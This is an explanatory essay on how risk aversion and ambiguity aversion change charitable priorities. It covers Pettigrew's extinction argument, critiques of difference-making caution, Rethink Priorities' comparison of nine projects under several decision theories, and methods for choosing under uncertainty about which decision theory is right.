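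Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, makes a more general argument of this kind. Given enough background uncertainty, many options with a higher expected value stochastically dominate rivals that they wouldn't dominate without it. When this happens, everyone who is cautious about the world should prefer the option with the higher expected value, whatever their risk function. This holds only under certain conditions, which the example above doesn't meet, because the world can fall below 0 with Bold but not if the funder does nothing.

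### Futures worse than extinction

REU and expected value agreed about extinction only because there were just two possible outcomes. Some possible futures may be worse than extinction, because most of the people in them live in misery. Preventing extinction makes those futures more likely too.

Say the chance of extinction is 0.2, of a good future 0.7 and of a bad future 0.1. An action cuts the chance of extinction by 0.01, and the probability it frees goes to good and bad futures in the ratio of 7 to 1. The good future is worth 1, extinction 0 and the bad future -b. The chance of a good future rises by 0.00875 and that of a bad one by 0.00125, so:

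Change in EV = 0.00875 - 0.00125b

Change in REU = (0.70875² - 0.7²) - (0.9² - 0.89875²)b ≈ 0.01233 - 0.00225b

The action lowers expected value when the bad future is more than 7 times as bad as the good one is good. It lowers REU with p² when that ratio, b, is above about 5.5, or 5.4 for a much smaller action. If b is between the REU threshold and 7, a risk-neutral person wants extinction to be less likely and a cautious person wants it to be more likely, even though both care only about how the world turns out.

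The band is narrow because good futures are likely in this example. For small actions, the tipping point under p² is 7 × 0.7/0.9, where 0.7 is the chance of a good future and 0.9 is the chance of avoiding a bad one. If good futures were rare, the 0.7 would be smaller and caution would make a much bigger difference.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, builds a model in which they are very rare. His target is longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future and improve the lives in it. One unit of value is a year of human life at an extraordinary level of happiness.

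| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 0.99 |
| Extinct within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | -10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can give to a Happy Future Fund, which lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and raises the probabilities of the other three outcomes in proportion. Or she can give to a Quiet End Foundation, which works for a peaceful end to humanity and has the reverse effect on the probabilities. The first gift adds about a billion units of expected value. Under the moderately cautious risk function p^1.5, however, it lowers risk-weighted expected value by about 9 million units, and the gift to the Quiet End Foundation raises it by about as much.

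The Happy Future Fund adds 100 times as much probability to the long happy future as to the long miserable one. But under p^1.5, probability added to the long happy future, which only 1 world in 100,000 will reach, counts about 1/316 as much as probability added to the worst case. The fund switches from good to bad at a power of about 1.41. If the long happy future instead had a probability of 0.5 and the miserable one 0.005, the same donor would oppose the fund only if misery were about 71 times as bad as happiness is good. So the alarming result depends at least as much on the rarity of very good futures as on the donor's caution. Someone who thinks such futures are much more likely can be quite risk-averse and still want humanity to survive.

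Pettigrew doesn't advise anyone to hasten extinction. He expects many readers to take the result as a reason to reject the longtermist's theory of value, or consequentialism itself, but he is agnostic. One could also reject the cautious decision theory.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, non-identity, and extinction*, argue that we shouldn't work to hasten extinction even if significant risk aversion is warranted. One reason to agree is that we might be able to spend money on making miserable futures less likely without preventing happy ones. Under every increasing risk function, moving a thousandth of the probability from the bad future to the good one is better than moving it to extinction. This helps only if such work exists at a comparable price, a practical question that we can't settle with decision theory.

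### Whose attitude to risk?

So far, the donor has used her own risk function. Pettigrew also considers the view that she should use one reflecting the risk attitudes of everyone her choice affects, perhaps with extra weight on the more cautious. Most people are fairly risk-averse, so on this view even a risk-neutral donor might have to favour the Quiet End Foundation.

That extension draws on Buchak's argument from the injured acquaintance, which Mogensen applies to the long-run future to criticise it. We don't know future people's attitudes to risk, just as we don't know the acquaintance's, so Buchak concludes that when a choice mainly affects a large group of future people, we should give much more weight to the worse consequences than to the better ones. She applies this to climate policy, where it supports something close to the precautionary principle.

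Mogensen objects to scoring a gamble for each person before adding up the scores. In his coin toss between Afryea and Beom-seok, this meant rejecting a guaranteed gain in total welfare. A consequentialist can't accept that, and Pettigrew's argument is supposed to start from consequentialism. Mogensen also argues that the method may break down when the choice affects who will exist. A person's score for a gamble depends on how she fares in each outcome, and in some outcomes she is never born.

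The alternative is to apply caution to total welfare, as Pettigrew does. This works for changing populations but, as in the coin toss, ignores each person's caution about her own life. Mogensen concludes that no known method both respects people's attitudes to risk and gives acceptable results when the population can vary.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh go further and deny that we need to take other people's attitudes to risk into account at all. They also argue that a version of the non-identity problem undermines the case for considering future people's attitudes. In the original problem, our choices help determine who will be born, so it is hard to say that a choice is worse for the people born as a result. Similarly, our choices can affect future people's attitudes to risk, so there may be no fixed set of attitudes to defer to.

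### Many people, each making a difference

None of these objections touches difference-making risk aversion, which has problems of its own. Greaves and colleagues argue that it conflicts with benevolence, by which they mean wanting the world to be better. Their first argument uses a coin toss that affects both the background and the payoff of each option. With one of their payoffs set at 25, the value of the world is:

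| Option | Heads | Tails | Difference from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | – |
| A | 20 | 10 | +10 or +10 |
| B | 10 | 25 | 0 or +25 |

B stochastically dominates A, since each gives a half chance of 10, and otherwise B gives 25 and A gives 20. But someone who applies p² to the difference she makes scores A at 10 and B at 6.25, so she chooses A, the worse gamble for the world, because it guarantees that she will improve things.

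Tarsney's argument suggests that the problem extends beyond contrived-looking examples like this one, in which the same coin determines both how the world goes and how well each option works. If wide background uncertainty makes many options with higher expected value dominant, cautious difference-makers will often choose dominated options even without such a correlation.

The second argument of Greaves and colleagues concerns people who act separately. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but also does a small harm, say as bad as losing half a life. The risky one saves either four lives or none, with equal probability, and if both men choose it, exactly one of them will succeed. If each applies p² to the difference he makes himself, he scores the safe project at 1.5 and the risky one at 1, so both choose the safe project. Together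 they achieve the equivalent of saving three lives, whereas two risky projects would have saved four for certain, which both men agree is better for the world.

Neither of them is wrong about the facts or about what the other would do. Yet even with the better result, whichever of them saved nobody would wish he had played safe. Greaves and colleagues see this as a sign that each cares too much about his own place in the world.

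The same thing happens with a thousand donors. If each judges by their own difference under p², they will all fund Steady and together produce 1,000 units. If they all funded Bold instead, and the outcomes were independent, they would produce 5,000 units on average, with well under a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing fewer than 1,000. Each donor rejects Bold as too risky, even though the group would almost certainly produce more if they all chose it.

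Ambiguity aversion can lead to the same loss. In another of their cases, Bussaba and Rochana each bet on a draw from one of two urns. One urn is half black balls and half red, and the mix in the other is unknown. Bussaba wins if the ball is black, and Rochana wins if it is red. A winning bet saves 10 lives on the known urn and the equivalent of 10.5 on the unknown one. If both bet on the same urn, exactly one of them wins, so both choosing the unknown urn would guarantee the equivalent of 10.5 lives saved instead of 10. But if each is averse enough to ambiguity about how many lives she herself saves, both bet on the known urn.

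### What a defender can say

Well-meaning people can fail to coordinate whatever their preferences. Greaves and colleagues give several examples, including two friends who miss each other at lunch because each has a false belief about where the other will go. They set these cases aside because better information would fix them. They also prove that if everyone maximises expected utility with the same utility function and the same beliefs, at least one stable set of choices is among the best available. In a case that is harder to dismiss, two people who care only about the world, one risk-neutral and one risk-averse, can also end up with a result that is certain to be worse than another they could have reached. Counting risk in the world therefore doesn't guarantee that people will avoid this kind of loss unless they also share an attitude to risk. Greaves and colleagues answer that benevolence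 may require a particular degree of risk aversion, or that such cases resemble a disagreement about probabilities.

Another possible solution is to be cautious about what a group achieves together. Rio and Renzo would then both take the risk. But it is hard to say why the group should contain just the two of them. If it is widened to include everyone, Greaves and colleagues suspect that the view turns back into ordinary concern for the world.

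A defender can also say that making a difference matters in itself. A donor whose money achieves nothing may feel that her sacrifice was wasted, and that a smaller, surer success would have given her life more meaning. Greaves and colleagues accept that this is psychologically plausible, but reply that if the meaning is supposed to come from being benevolent, it makes little sense to seek it through choices a benevolent person would reject. The reply is persuasive for donors who say they want to do the most good, but less so for someone who openly gives some weight to her own part in events.

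The more modest, practical defence is that a grantmaker can estimate what her grant will change but has almost no idea how good the world will be overall, so caution about her own effects may be the only kind she can apply. But the table for Steady, Moderate and Bold shows that this ignorance is itself a reason to take more risk.

### The choice of baseline

Someone who is cautious about the difference they make has to choose a baseline to measure it from. Replacing one baseline of fixed value with another doesn't change how the options rank. But the value of what happens by default is usually uncertain, and then the choice of baseline can change which option ranks highest.

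In the coin toss example, option A scores 10 and option B scores 6.25 when measured from doing nothing, so a foundation starting there chooses A. Now suppose a foundation funds B by default every year unless someone objects. Switching to A would make things 10 better on heads and 15 worse on tails, which scores -15 + 0.25 × 25 = -8.75, so the foundation stays with B. If A were the default, switching to B would score -3.75, so the foundation would stay with A. Three foundations with the same beliefs, values and risk function would therefore reach different decisions because they measured from different baselines. A funder who counts risk in the world chooses B in all three cases, since she compares the possible worlds directly and needs a baseline only to say whether an option is better than nothing.

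Greaves and colleagues consider dropping the fixed baseline and measuring each option's difference from the option it is being compared with. They note that with risk aversion this leads to cycles, in which each option is ranked below another. The forum post *Better difference-making views* proposes several repairs. One is to sort each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them, so that it no longer matters which outcomes occur in the same state. After sorting, doing nothing gives 0 and 10, A gives 10 and 20, and B gives 10 and 25. The differences from doing nothing are then 10 and 10 for A and 10 and 15 for B, so A, the dominated option, no longer ranks above B.

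Another repair is to stop treating inaction as special and let every option serve as a baseline. *Better difference-making views* acknowledges that this has drawbacks. In most versions, whether A beats B can depend on whether some third option is available. They could also support risky bets on the far future even more strongly than risk neutrality does, which would disappoint anyone who turned to difference-making to avoid long shots.

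## What happened when the same charities were first scored under several theories?

These disputes about risk matter little in practice if every attitude to risk ranks real projects in the same order. In 2023, Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities tested this on nine projects. *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, which presents her results, seems to be the first detailed comparison of its kind. Buchak had treated the effect of attitudes to risk and ambiguity on which cause to support as a philosophical question. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* describes an earlier report on animals, in which one kind of risk aversion strengthened the case for helping insects and two other kinds weakened it. Duffy extended the exercise to global health and catastrophic risk. Rethink Priorities has since built a new grant model, so her figures are out of date, but they show how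 much a ranking can depend on the decision theory.

### The projects and their chances

Two of the projects are in global health. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bednets, and the other lobbies for road safety laws in developing countries, with about a 24% chance of success. Three projects help farmed animals: campaigns to get companies to stop using eggs from caged hens, an effort to have shrimp stunned before slaughter, and a hypothetical project to reduce ammonia in the water of shrimp farms.

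The other four projects try to prevent global catastrophes, including existential ones, which would destroy most of the value of the future. Duffy models a risky project and a conservative one. The risky project is less likely to have any effect, and its effect is less certain to be good, but it does more good in expectation. Each has a near-term version, whose effects last 100 to 1,000 years, and a long-term version, whose effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years, both with 90% confidence.

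Duffy measures benefits in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted per $1,000, where one DALY is the loss of a year of full health. To put animals on this scale, she estimates their probability of being sentient and their welfare range, which is how intense their pleasures and pains can be relative to a human's.

| Animal | Chance of sentience | Welfare range if sentient (human = 1) | Average welfare range |
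|---|---|---|---|
| Hen | 75–95%, average about 90% | 0.02 to 1 | 0.29 |
| Shrimp | 20–70%, average 40% | 0.01 to 2 | 0.44 |

A shrimp has a higher average than a hen because its distribution is wider. Both distributions have the same midpoint, about 0.14, but the very high values in the shrimp distribution pull up its average. A risk-neutral funder counts those values in full, while a funder who wants to be sure of doing good gives them less weight, which lowers the scores of shrimp projects more than those of hen campaigns.

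The results for the catastrophe projects depend heavily on the chance of backfiring. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, describes a companion study by Duffy that counts only the next 120 to 180 years. In one of that study's scenarios, a project has a 20% chance of changing the level of risk, and any change has a 55% chance of being for the better. The project therefore has an 11% chance of doing good, a 9% chance of doing harm and an 80% chance of having no effect, very close to Bold's probabilities. With Bold's payoffs of +100 and -50, it would have an expected value of 6.5 and an REU of -7.4 under p².

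The companion study also finds that, over the next 180 years or so, bednets are roughly as cost-effective as projects that reduce catastrophic risk by less than 0.015 percentage points per billion dollars. Clatterbuck concludes that a project with a large enough effect on risk can withstand a low chance of success and a fair chance of backfiring. With more realistic effects, it becomes extremely important how likely a project is to backfire and how much harm that would do.

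### Five ways of being cautious

Duffy compares a project's expected value with its scores under five cautious methods. Two of these methods apply REU and WLU to the difference the project makes. Under both, a project to prevent catastrophes does good only if it averts one that would otherwise have happened, so it will most likely make no difference.

Another method treats a lower risk of catastrophe as an achievement in itself. A project's value would be easy to calculate if we knew how much it lowered the risk, but estimates vary widely, and some suggest that it raises the risk. Duffy therefore combines many estimates of the expected difference a project makes and gives extra weight to the worst, which is a form of ambiguity aversion. Suppose four invented estimates of a project's expected value are equally credible: -4, 0, 4 and 12. Their average is 3. If we weight them 7, 5, 3 and 1,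 from worst to best, the average falls to -0.25, and the project becomes worse than doing nothing.

Duffy admits that the right account of making a difference may lie between these two. A grant may be one of several that are each necessary to avert a catastrophe, though none would be enough alone. She leaves this case out because it is hard to model.

In the remaining two methods, Duffy scores each project by how much it raises the REU of the whole world, first without ambiguity aversion and then with it. She distinguishes eight possible states of the world, according to whether hens are sentient and suffering immensely, whether shrimp are, and whether a catastrophe destroys the value of the future.

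Duffy illustrates the strength of these attitudes with a choice between saving 10 people for certain and a chance of saving 1,000. A risk-neutral person takes the gamble if its chance of success is above 1%. The moderate setting for REU of the difference, 0.05, describes someone who requires at least 5%. If her risk function is a power of the probability, the power is about 1.54, and she gives the worse half of the outcomes 1.9 times the weight of the better half, well within the limit of five that Buchak considers reasonable. The moderate setting for WLU, 0.10, is instead a coefficient in the weight function, so "moderate" need not mean the same amount of caution under both rules.

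### How the rankings and signs changed

Duffy reports her results as powers of ten. The table converts her revised figures from November 2023 into ordinary numbers per $1,000, rounded to two digits. The units differ between columns, so figures can only be compared within a column.

| Project | EV | REU of the difference | WLU of the difference | Expected difference, lower ambiguity aversion | Expected difference, higher ambiguity aversion | REU of the world | REU of the world, higher ambiguity aversion |
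|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky catastrophe project, long-term | 100,000 | -200,000 | -250,000 | 5,000 | -130,000 | 20,000 | -16,000 |
| Conservative catastrophe project, long-term | 40,000 | -6,300 | -6,300 | 40,000 | 25,000 | 7,900 | 4,000 |
| Shrimp, ammonia | 1,600 | 130 | 160 | 790 | 63 | 500 | 79 |
| Risky catastrophe project, near-term | 1,600 | -2,000 | -2,000 | 50 | -1,300 | 200 | -160 |
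| Hen campaigns | 1,300 | 630 | 400 | 790 | 630 | 1,300 | 630 |
| Conservative catastrophe project, near-term | 630 | -63 | -40 | 400 | 320 | 79 | 40 |
| Shrimp, stunning | 40 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 20 | 5.9 | 25 | 10 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 20 | 16 | 13 | 20 | 16 | 20 | 16 |
| Road safety | 20 | 7.4 | 3.8 | 13 | 7.8 | – | – |

The long-term risky project has the highest expected value, but it scores lowest in four of the six cautious columns. Making its effects last longer doesn't help, because this increases the possible harm as well as the possible benefit. Under REU of the difference, the long-term version scores about a hundred times worse than the near-term one.

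Even very slight caution can produce these negative signs. Duffy finds that someone who requires a 3% chance of saving the 1,000 people would fund none of the catastrophe projects under REU of the difference. If that person's risk function is a power of p, they count the worse half of the outcomes only about 1.5 times as heavily as the better half.

Caution about the world, without ambiguity aversion, instead leaves every project that Duffy scores this way positive, with the two long-term catastrophe projects still ranked highest. This fits the earlier case of a future that is either good or lost. Adding strong ambiguity aversion turns the risky projects negative but not the conservative ones, which have a higher chance of helping and a lower chance of backfiring.

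Attitude to risk also matters within a single cause. Lobbying for road safety has nearly the same expected value as bednets, but it usually fails, and under WLU it scores less than a third as high as bednets.

The signs of the scores in the table are probably more reliable than their sizes. The long-term conservative project's WLU score went from hundreds below zero in the first edition to thousands below zero in the revised one. Duffy acknowledges that many of the inputs are guesses or considered judgments, and she doesn't present the results as settled estimates of cost-effectiveness.

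### Why the hen campaigns held up

The hen campaigns are positive in every column, scoring between about 30 and 60 times as high as the Against Malaria Foundation. Rethink Priorities calls a project robust if its cost-effectiveness relative to other projects doesn't fall dramatically or become negative once risk aversion is applied. The campaigns meet this standard for nearly all the attitudes tested, except the most cautious setting of WLU, which ranks them below doing nothing. They do good in most of the simulations but have a small chance of doing a great deal of harm, and at that setting the possible harm outweighs the good.

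Several assumptions support the result. Hens are very likely to be sentient, so there is little risk that the campaigns are wasted on creatures that feel nothing. Billions of hens live in cages, and there is evidence that the campaigns reach many of them per dollar, though Duffy assumes the campaigns have become 20% to 60% less cost-effective than 2019 estimates suggested. Caution about the world also supports the result, because a cautious person most wants to improve bad states of the world, including one in which billions of hens are suffering.

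The welfare range matters most for the comparison with bednets. If a hen's range is only 0.01 to 0.04, Duffy still expects the campaigns to be more cost-effective than the Against Malaria Foundation, but by less than a factor of ten. On her risk-neutral figures, the two would be equally cost-effective if the average range were about 0.005, or one two-hundredth of a human's.

For shrimp, disagreement about moral weights can matter far more than disagreement about risk. The ammonia project's score varies by a factor of about 25 across the columns where Duffy uses DALYs or a cautious version of them. In a discussion of Rethink Priorities' 2026 fund for giving across causes, Vasco Grilo argues that one could reasonably weight animals by neuron count, which would make a shrimp count for about a millionth of a human. The project's expected value would then fall from 1,600 to less than 0.01. Comparing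 decision theories can't show this, because every column uses the same moral weights.

### The animals in the soil

Grilo's main objection is that the study leaves out effects on soil insects. Hens kept in different conditions need different amounts of feed, and people may eat fewer eggs if prices rise. Both change how much land is farmed, and so how many ants and termites live in the soil. Using welfare ranges from Rethink Priorities' own research, Grilo estimates that the effect on these insects is much larger than the effect on the hens. But he has little idea whether it is good or bad, partly because nobody knows whether the insects' lives are worth living. He therefore doesn't know whether the campaigns help or harm animals overall.

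Duffy replies that Rethink Priorities doesn't include such indirect effects, and that their size and direction are deeply uncertain. She thinks modelling is most useful when researchers know enough to decide which effects to include and have some evidence for the main numbers. No framework yet exists for analysing indirect effects comprehensively and equally across all projects, so she thinks speculating about how they would change the recommendations would be irresponsible.

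Grilo points out that the fund's model includes effects more than 500 years from now, which are also very uncertain. Duffy answers that researchers have already developed ways to model those effects, and that people broadly agree that the end of civilisation would be bad. Neither is true of soil animals. She accepts that a sceptic may reasonably give the distant future no weight. Another commenter, Nick Laing, would leave out both the distant future and soil animals.

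Her reply is a good reason not to publish a precise figure for soil animals, but a weaker defence of the claim that the hen campaigns are robust, because leaving an effect out of a calculation has the same result as setting it to zero. Grilo suggests using wide distributions instead, which would at least show how large the effect must be to change the ranking. But his objection applies to most projects that change what people eat or how they use land, so it doesn't by itself favour any rival.

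How much damage the objection does depends on the kind of caution. Suppose a campaign is worth +1 to hens and changes the number of soil animals by 2%. Their total welfare is equally likely to be -1,000 or +1,000 without the campaign, so the effect on them is either +20 or -20. The expected value of the campaign is still 1, but its scores under p² are:

| Effect on the number of soil animals | EV | REU of the difference | Gain in REU of the world |
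|---|---|---|---|
| 2% fewer | 1 | -9 | 11 |
| 2% more | 1 | -9 | -9 |

Someone cautious about the difference she makes rejects the campaign in both cases. Michael St Jules points out in the same discussion that someone cautious about the world favours it if it means fewer soil animals, since the worst possibility is a large number of them living miserable lives. Grilo had argued that the campaigns make the worst outcomes more likely because their effects are so uncertain. St Jules replies that Grilo is treating the outcome of inaction as fixed, although the world is just as uncertain if nobody acts. Grilo eventually agrees he was wrong to treat the campaign's effect as independent of how the world would otherwise turn out, but he still thinks his objection holds for difference-making and ambiguity aversion.

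### The policy that followed

In *How Rethink Priorities is Addressing Risk and Uncertainty*, Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford announced in November 2023 that the organisation would keep calculating expected value and add REU and WLU. They think every theory has serious weaknesses and no argument for one over the others is decisive. They also think a funder could ignore the other theories only if she were unreasonably confident, perhaps more than 90%, in one theory or in a group of theories that agree.

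They want to use the scores to find projects that are good under several theories, and they give the hen campaigns as an example. They say these campaigns are never the worst option and rarely have negative value when only the next few generations are counted. If no such project is available, they may divide resources among reasonable approaches. They also hope the calculations will help colleagues who agree about the facts see that they disagree about risk. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Aversion in Wild Animal Welfare* later applied the same kinds of risk aversion to wild animals, partly because funders who don't know what their own risk aversion implies may end up doing nothing.

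One reader of Rethink Priorities' announcement was increasingly open to other decision theories but not convinced that any was a clearly good alternative to expected value. This doubt affects how much weight agreement among several theories deserves, because doing well on REU and WLU is no reason to favor a project if both theories are mistaken.

The check helps show what a verdict depends on. Two funders might argue about whether the near-term risky catastrophe project is good without noticing that they agree about its effects. The table shows that the sign of its score depends on whether they are cautious about the difference they make or about how the world turns out, and on how strongly they dislike ambiguity.

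But whether a project passes depends on which attitudes are tested. As a risk function becomes more cautious, the REU of a project approaches the value of its worst outcome, so any project with some chance of harm fails if the set includes a cautious enough attitude. The hen campaigns already fail at the most cautious WLU setting. Counting the columns in a project's favor is no better, because an analyst can add more versions of a theory she likes. "Never the worst option" is a weaker test still, since adding one terrible project to the list lets all the others pass.

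A positive score under every theory is also a poor guide to which project is best. The Against Malaria Foundation has the steadiest scores in the table, between 13 and 20, but the hen campaigns score higher in every column. These figures therefore give a funder no reason to prefer the foundation under any of the theories.

Comparing projects in pairs is more informative. The hen campaigns also beat shrimp stunning and the near-term conservative catastrophe project in every column, so a funder who accepts the inputs can rank them above both without choosing a theory. She would need to choose one to rank them against the long-term conservative project, which beats them in five of the seven columns and has about 30 times their expected value, but is worse than doing nothing in the other two.

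## How should one choose when unsure which decision theory is right?

A funder may need a decision theory to rank her projects but not fully trust any theory. Suppose her credences, or degrees of belief, are 50% in expected value, 30% in REU with the risk function p² and 20% in WLU with the stepped weights. Her options are Steady, Moderate, Bold and doing nothing, with the same scores as before.

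| Theory | Credence | Steady | Moderate | Bold | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EV | 50% | 1 | 2.8 | 5 | 0 |
| REU | 30% | 1 | 0.52 | -8.5 | 0 |
| WLU | 20% | 1 | 1.16 | -4.76 | 0 |

Philosophers have proposed many ways to turn a table like this into a decision. Most of them had uncertainty about moral theories in mind, but their methods need only credences and either scores or rankings, so they also work for decision theories.

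### Following the favourite theory

The simplest rule is to act on the theory one trusts most. For this funder that is EV, so she backs Bold. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a survey of such rules, grants that this fits the common-sense idea of acting on what you most strongly believe. The drawback is that her doubts have no effect. Half her confidence is in theories on which Bold is worse than doing nothing, yet she makes the same choice she would make if she were certain of EV.

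The rule's recommendation also depends on how finely she divides the theories. She might split EV into its causal and evidential versions and give each 25%. The two versions agree about all three projects, yet the split makes REU her favourite theory, at 30%, so she has to back Steady. If she then divided REU into versions with different risk functions, EV might become the favourite again.

### The case for hedging

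MacAskill thinks that doubt about decision theory should affect what we choose, and he uses it to explain why people's intuitions seem to favour causal theories in some cases and evidential theories in others. In one of his examples, a predictor who is almost never wrong has set out a closed box and an open box containing a stick of gum. If the predictor expected you to take only the closed box, he put a wish in it that will save a million dying children. If he expected you to take both, he left it empty.

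Evidential theories favour taking only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always find the wish. Causal theories favour taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box, and taking both also gets you the gum. MacAskill finds it clearly wrong to take the gum. He then changes the prizes so that the open box holds a wish that saves a million children, and the closed box, if the predictor filled it, holds another such wish and a stick of gum. In this case, he finds it clearly wrong to leave the open box behind.

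Each theory recommends the same choice in both cases, so neither matches both reactions. But someone who has some confidence in each theory, and follows whichever one implies that more is at stake, would react as MacAskill does. If she faced both pairs of boxes at once, she would take only the closed box from the first pair and both boxes from the second. That combination is a mistake according to both theories, but it is the only one that never risks a million lives for a stick of gum.

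Robert Nozick, who first noticed this pattern, concluded instead that both principles are legitimate and that a correct theory gives weight to each. MacAskill replies that this leaves the weights unexplained, whereas on his account they are the person's credences. He also says he would react the same way if the gum were replaced by ten thousand lives, which counts against the suspicion that people don't really believe in the predictor. These are still one philosopher's intuitions about strange cases, and they concern a different dispute from the one about risk. But they suggest that in the risk dispute, too, an option can be a sensible hedge even if no theory ranks it first.

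### Expected choiceworthiness

The best-known way of hedging is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which treats doubt about theories just as expected value treats doubt about facts:

Expected choiceworthiness = c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + cₙsₙ

Each s is the option's score under one theory, and the c beside it is the funder's credence in that theory. Steady scores 1 under every theory, so its average is 1. The others are:

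- Moderate: 0.5 × 2.8 + 0.3 × 0.52 + 0.2 × 1.16 = 1.79
- Bold: 0.5 × 5 - 0.3 × 8.5 - 0.2 × 4.76 = -1.0

So the funder should back Moderate, although only WLU, the theory she trusts least, ranks it first. WLU has very little influence on this result. If she drops it and rescales her other credences to 62.5% and 37.5%, Moderate still scores highest, at 1.95, compared with 1 for Steady and -0.06 for Bold. Neither remaining theory ranks Moderate first, but it has the highest score because it is a decent option under EV and only slightly worse than Steady under REU.

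The result for Bold is more fragile. If she keeps her credences in REU and WLU in the ratio 3 to 2, Bold becomes better than doing nothing once her credence in EV passes 58%, but it becomes the best option only above 78%.

### Do the scores share a scale?

These averages are meaningful only if a point on one theory's scale is worth as much as a point on another's. Multiplying every REU score by ten wouldn't change REU's ranking of the projects, but it would raise Steady's expected choiceworthiness to 3.7 and Moderate's to 3.19, so Steady would rank first. Carr (2022), in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, compares averaging scores that have no common scale to averaging inches with degrees Celsius.

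Carr nevertheless calls this the easy problem, because philosophers have proposed several promising solutions. Jacob Ross, for example, suggests finding a comparison on which the theories agree and using it to set a common unit. For theories of risk, the obvious choice is a comparison between guaranteed outcomes. EV, REU and WLU all give a guaranteed +1 a score of 1 and a guaranteed loss of 5 a score of -5, so each score is a sure-thing equivalent. REU's -8.5 for Bold means that a follower of REU regards funding Bold as being as bad as a guaranteed loss of 8.5. We can't multiply REU's scores by ten on this scale, because a guaranteed +1 would then score 10.

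MacAskill makes a similar proposal for causal and evidential theories, which agree in the many cases where an act is evidence only for what it causes. The proposal is more plausible for the funder's three theories than for most moral theories, because the three agree on what every outcome is worth and disagree only about how to weigh the chances. Moral theories can have much less in common, as when one values only happiness and another values only virtue.

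But we don't have to use this scale just because the theories agree about outcomes that are certain. With the smooth weights 100/(100 + x), WLU ranks gambles exactly as expected utility does with a curved utility function. We can scale that function so that 0 has a utility of 0 and a certain +1 has a utility of 1. Bold's expected utility is then -5.05, while its sure-thing equivalent is -4.76. If Bold's harm were 90 instead of 50, its expected utility would be about -86 and its sure-thing equivalent about -46. Someone certain of WLU would make the same choices on either scale, but in an average across theories, the expected-utility scale would give WLU almost twice as much influence over the evaluation of this more harmful version of Bold.

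To use sure-thing equivalents, the funder has to assume that the difference between certain losses of 45 and 46 matters as much as the difference between certain losses of 0 and 1. This is a natural assumption if she measures outcomes by the good they do and counts each unit equally, but it goes beyond the theories themselves, which only rank gambles.

Carr's "hard problem" concerns theories that rank options without indicating how much better one is than another, and so can't be included in an average. Carr doubts that it is ever rational to give such theories any credence, and imagines a choice between donating $5,000, donating $4,999 and bombing a school. A theory that couldn't represent bombing the school as much worse than donating $4,999 would be absurd. The same objection would apply to a decision theory that ranked Bold below doing nothing but gave no way to distinguish its harm from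 a trivial one.

### Votes and normalised scores

Other methods don't need a shared scale. Under Borda voting, which MacAskill has defended for theories that give only rankings, an option gets one point from each theory for every option ranked below it. Of the four options, Moderate is second under EV and REU, which gives it 2 points from each, and first under WLU, which gives it 3. Its credence-weighted total is therefore 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2. Steady gets 1.8, Bold 1.5 and doing nothing 0.5.

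People can manipulate Borda voting by changing the list of options. Suppose someone proposes two inferior copies of Bold, which yield +99 and +98 in the good outcome instead of +100. EV ranks both copies above Moderate, which widens Bold's lead under EV by 2 points. Bold also gains 2 points under each of the other theories because it beats its copies. Bold's total rises to 3.5 and Moderate's only to 3.2, so Bold wins.

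Normalising by spread keeps some information about how much better one option is than another. The funder divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary across the options, and then takes the credence-weighted average. MacAskill and colleagues base a chapter of *Moral Uncertainty* on work about such statistical methods. The standard deviations here are 1.90 for EV, 3.92 for REU and 2.41 for WLU. Dividing by them reduces the influence of the cautious theories, whose scores vary more because Bold scores so badly under them.

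| Method | Steady | Moderate | Bold | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | 1 | 1.79 | -1.0 | 0 |
| Borda points | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Scores divided by spread | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0 |

All three methods choose Moderate, but they disagree about whether Bold is better than doing nothing. Expected choiceworthiness ranks it below doing nothing, while the other two rank it above. Carr describes a related proposal by Ted Lockhart that makes the gap between the best and worst options the same for every theory. It also ranks Bold slightly above doing nothing. So even a funder who has settled her credences in the theories may not know whether she regards Bold as harmful until she has chosen a method for combining them.

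Normalised scores depend on the list of options too. A fifth project might have a 10% chance of +200, a 10% chance of -200 and otherwise no effect. Its EV is 0, and the two cautious theories rate it far below everything else. No theory ranks it above doing nothing, so adding it ought not to affect the choice. But it widens the spread of the cautious theories' scores so much that, after normalisation, their low scores for Bold hardly count, and Bold now beats Moderate by 1.04 to 0.76. To prevent this, the funder would need to measure spread over some standard set of options, and it isn't clear what that set should contain.

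The result also depends on the voting rule. If each theory's votes all go to a single option, Bold wins with 50%. Rethink Priorities' survey also covers approval voting, in which each theory's delegate supports every option the theory rates as good enough. If "good enough" means at least 80% of the best available score, Bold and Steady tie on 50% and Moderate gets 20%. If it means better than doing nothing, Moderate and Steady both get 100%.

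### Small credences and large stakes

Expected choiceworthiness takes account of how much is at stake under each theory, so a theory the funder barely believes can determine the choice. The extinction project discussed earlier has a one-in-a-million chance of turning a lost future into a good one. If the good future is worth a trillion units and the project has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing the reverse, its EV is 999,000, but the difference it makes scores about -2,000 under REU with p².

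Someone who is 99% confident in REU and 1% confident in EV would give the project an expected choiceworthiness of about +8,000, so she should fund it even though she is almost sure that the correct theory counts it as harmful. Any credence in EV above about 0.2% would be enough. Borda voting would reject the project, and so would dividing by spread if the only alternative is to do nothing, because neither method gives a theory more weight for having 500 times as much at stake.

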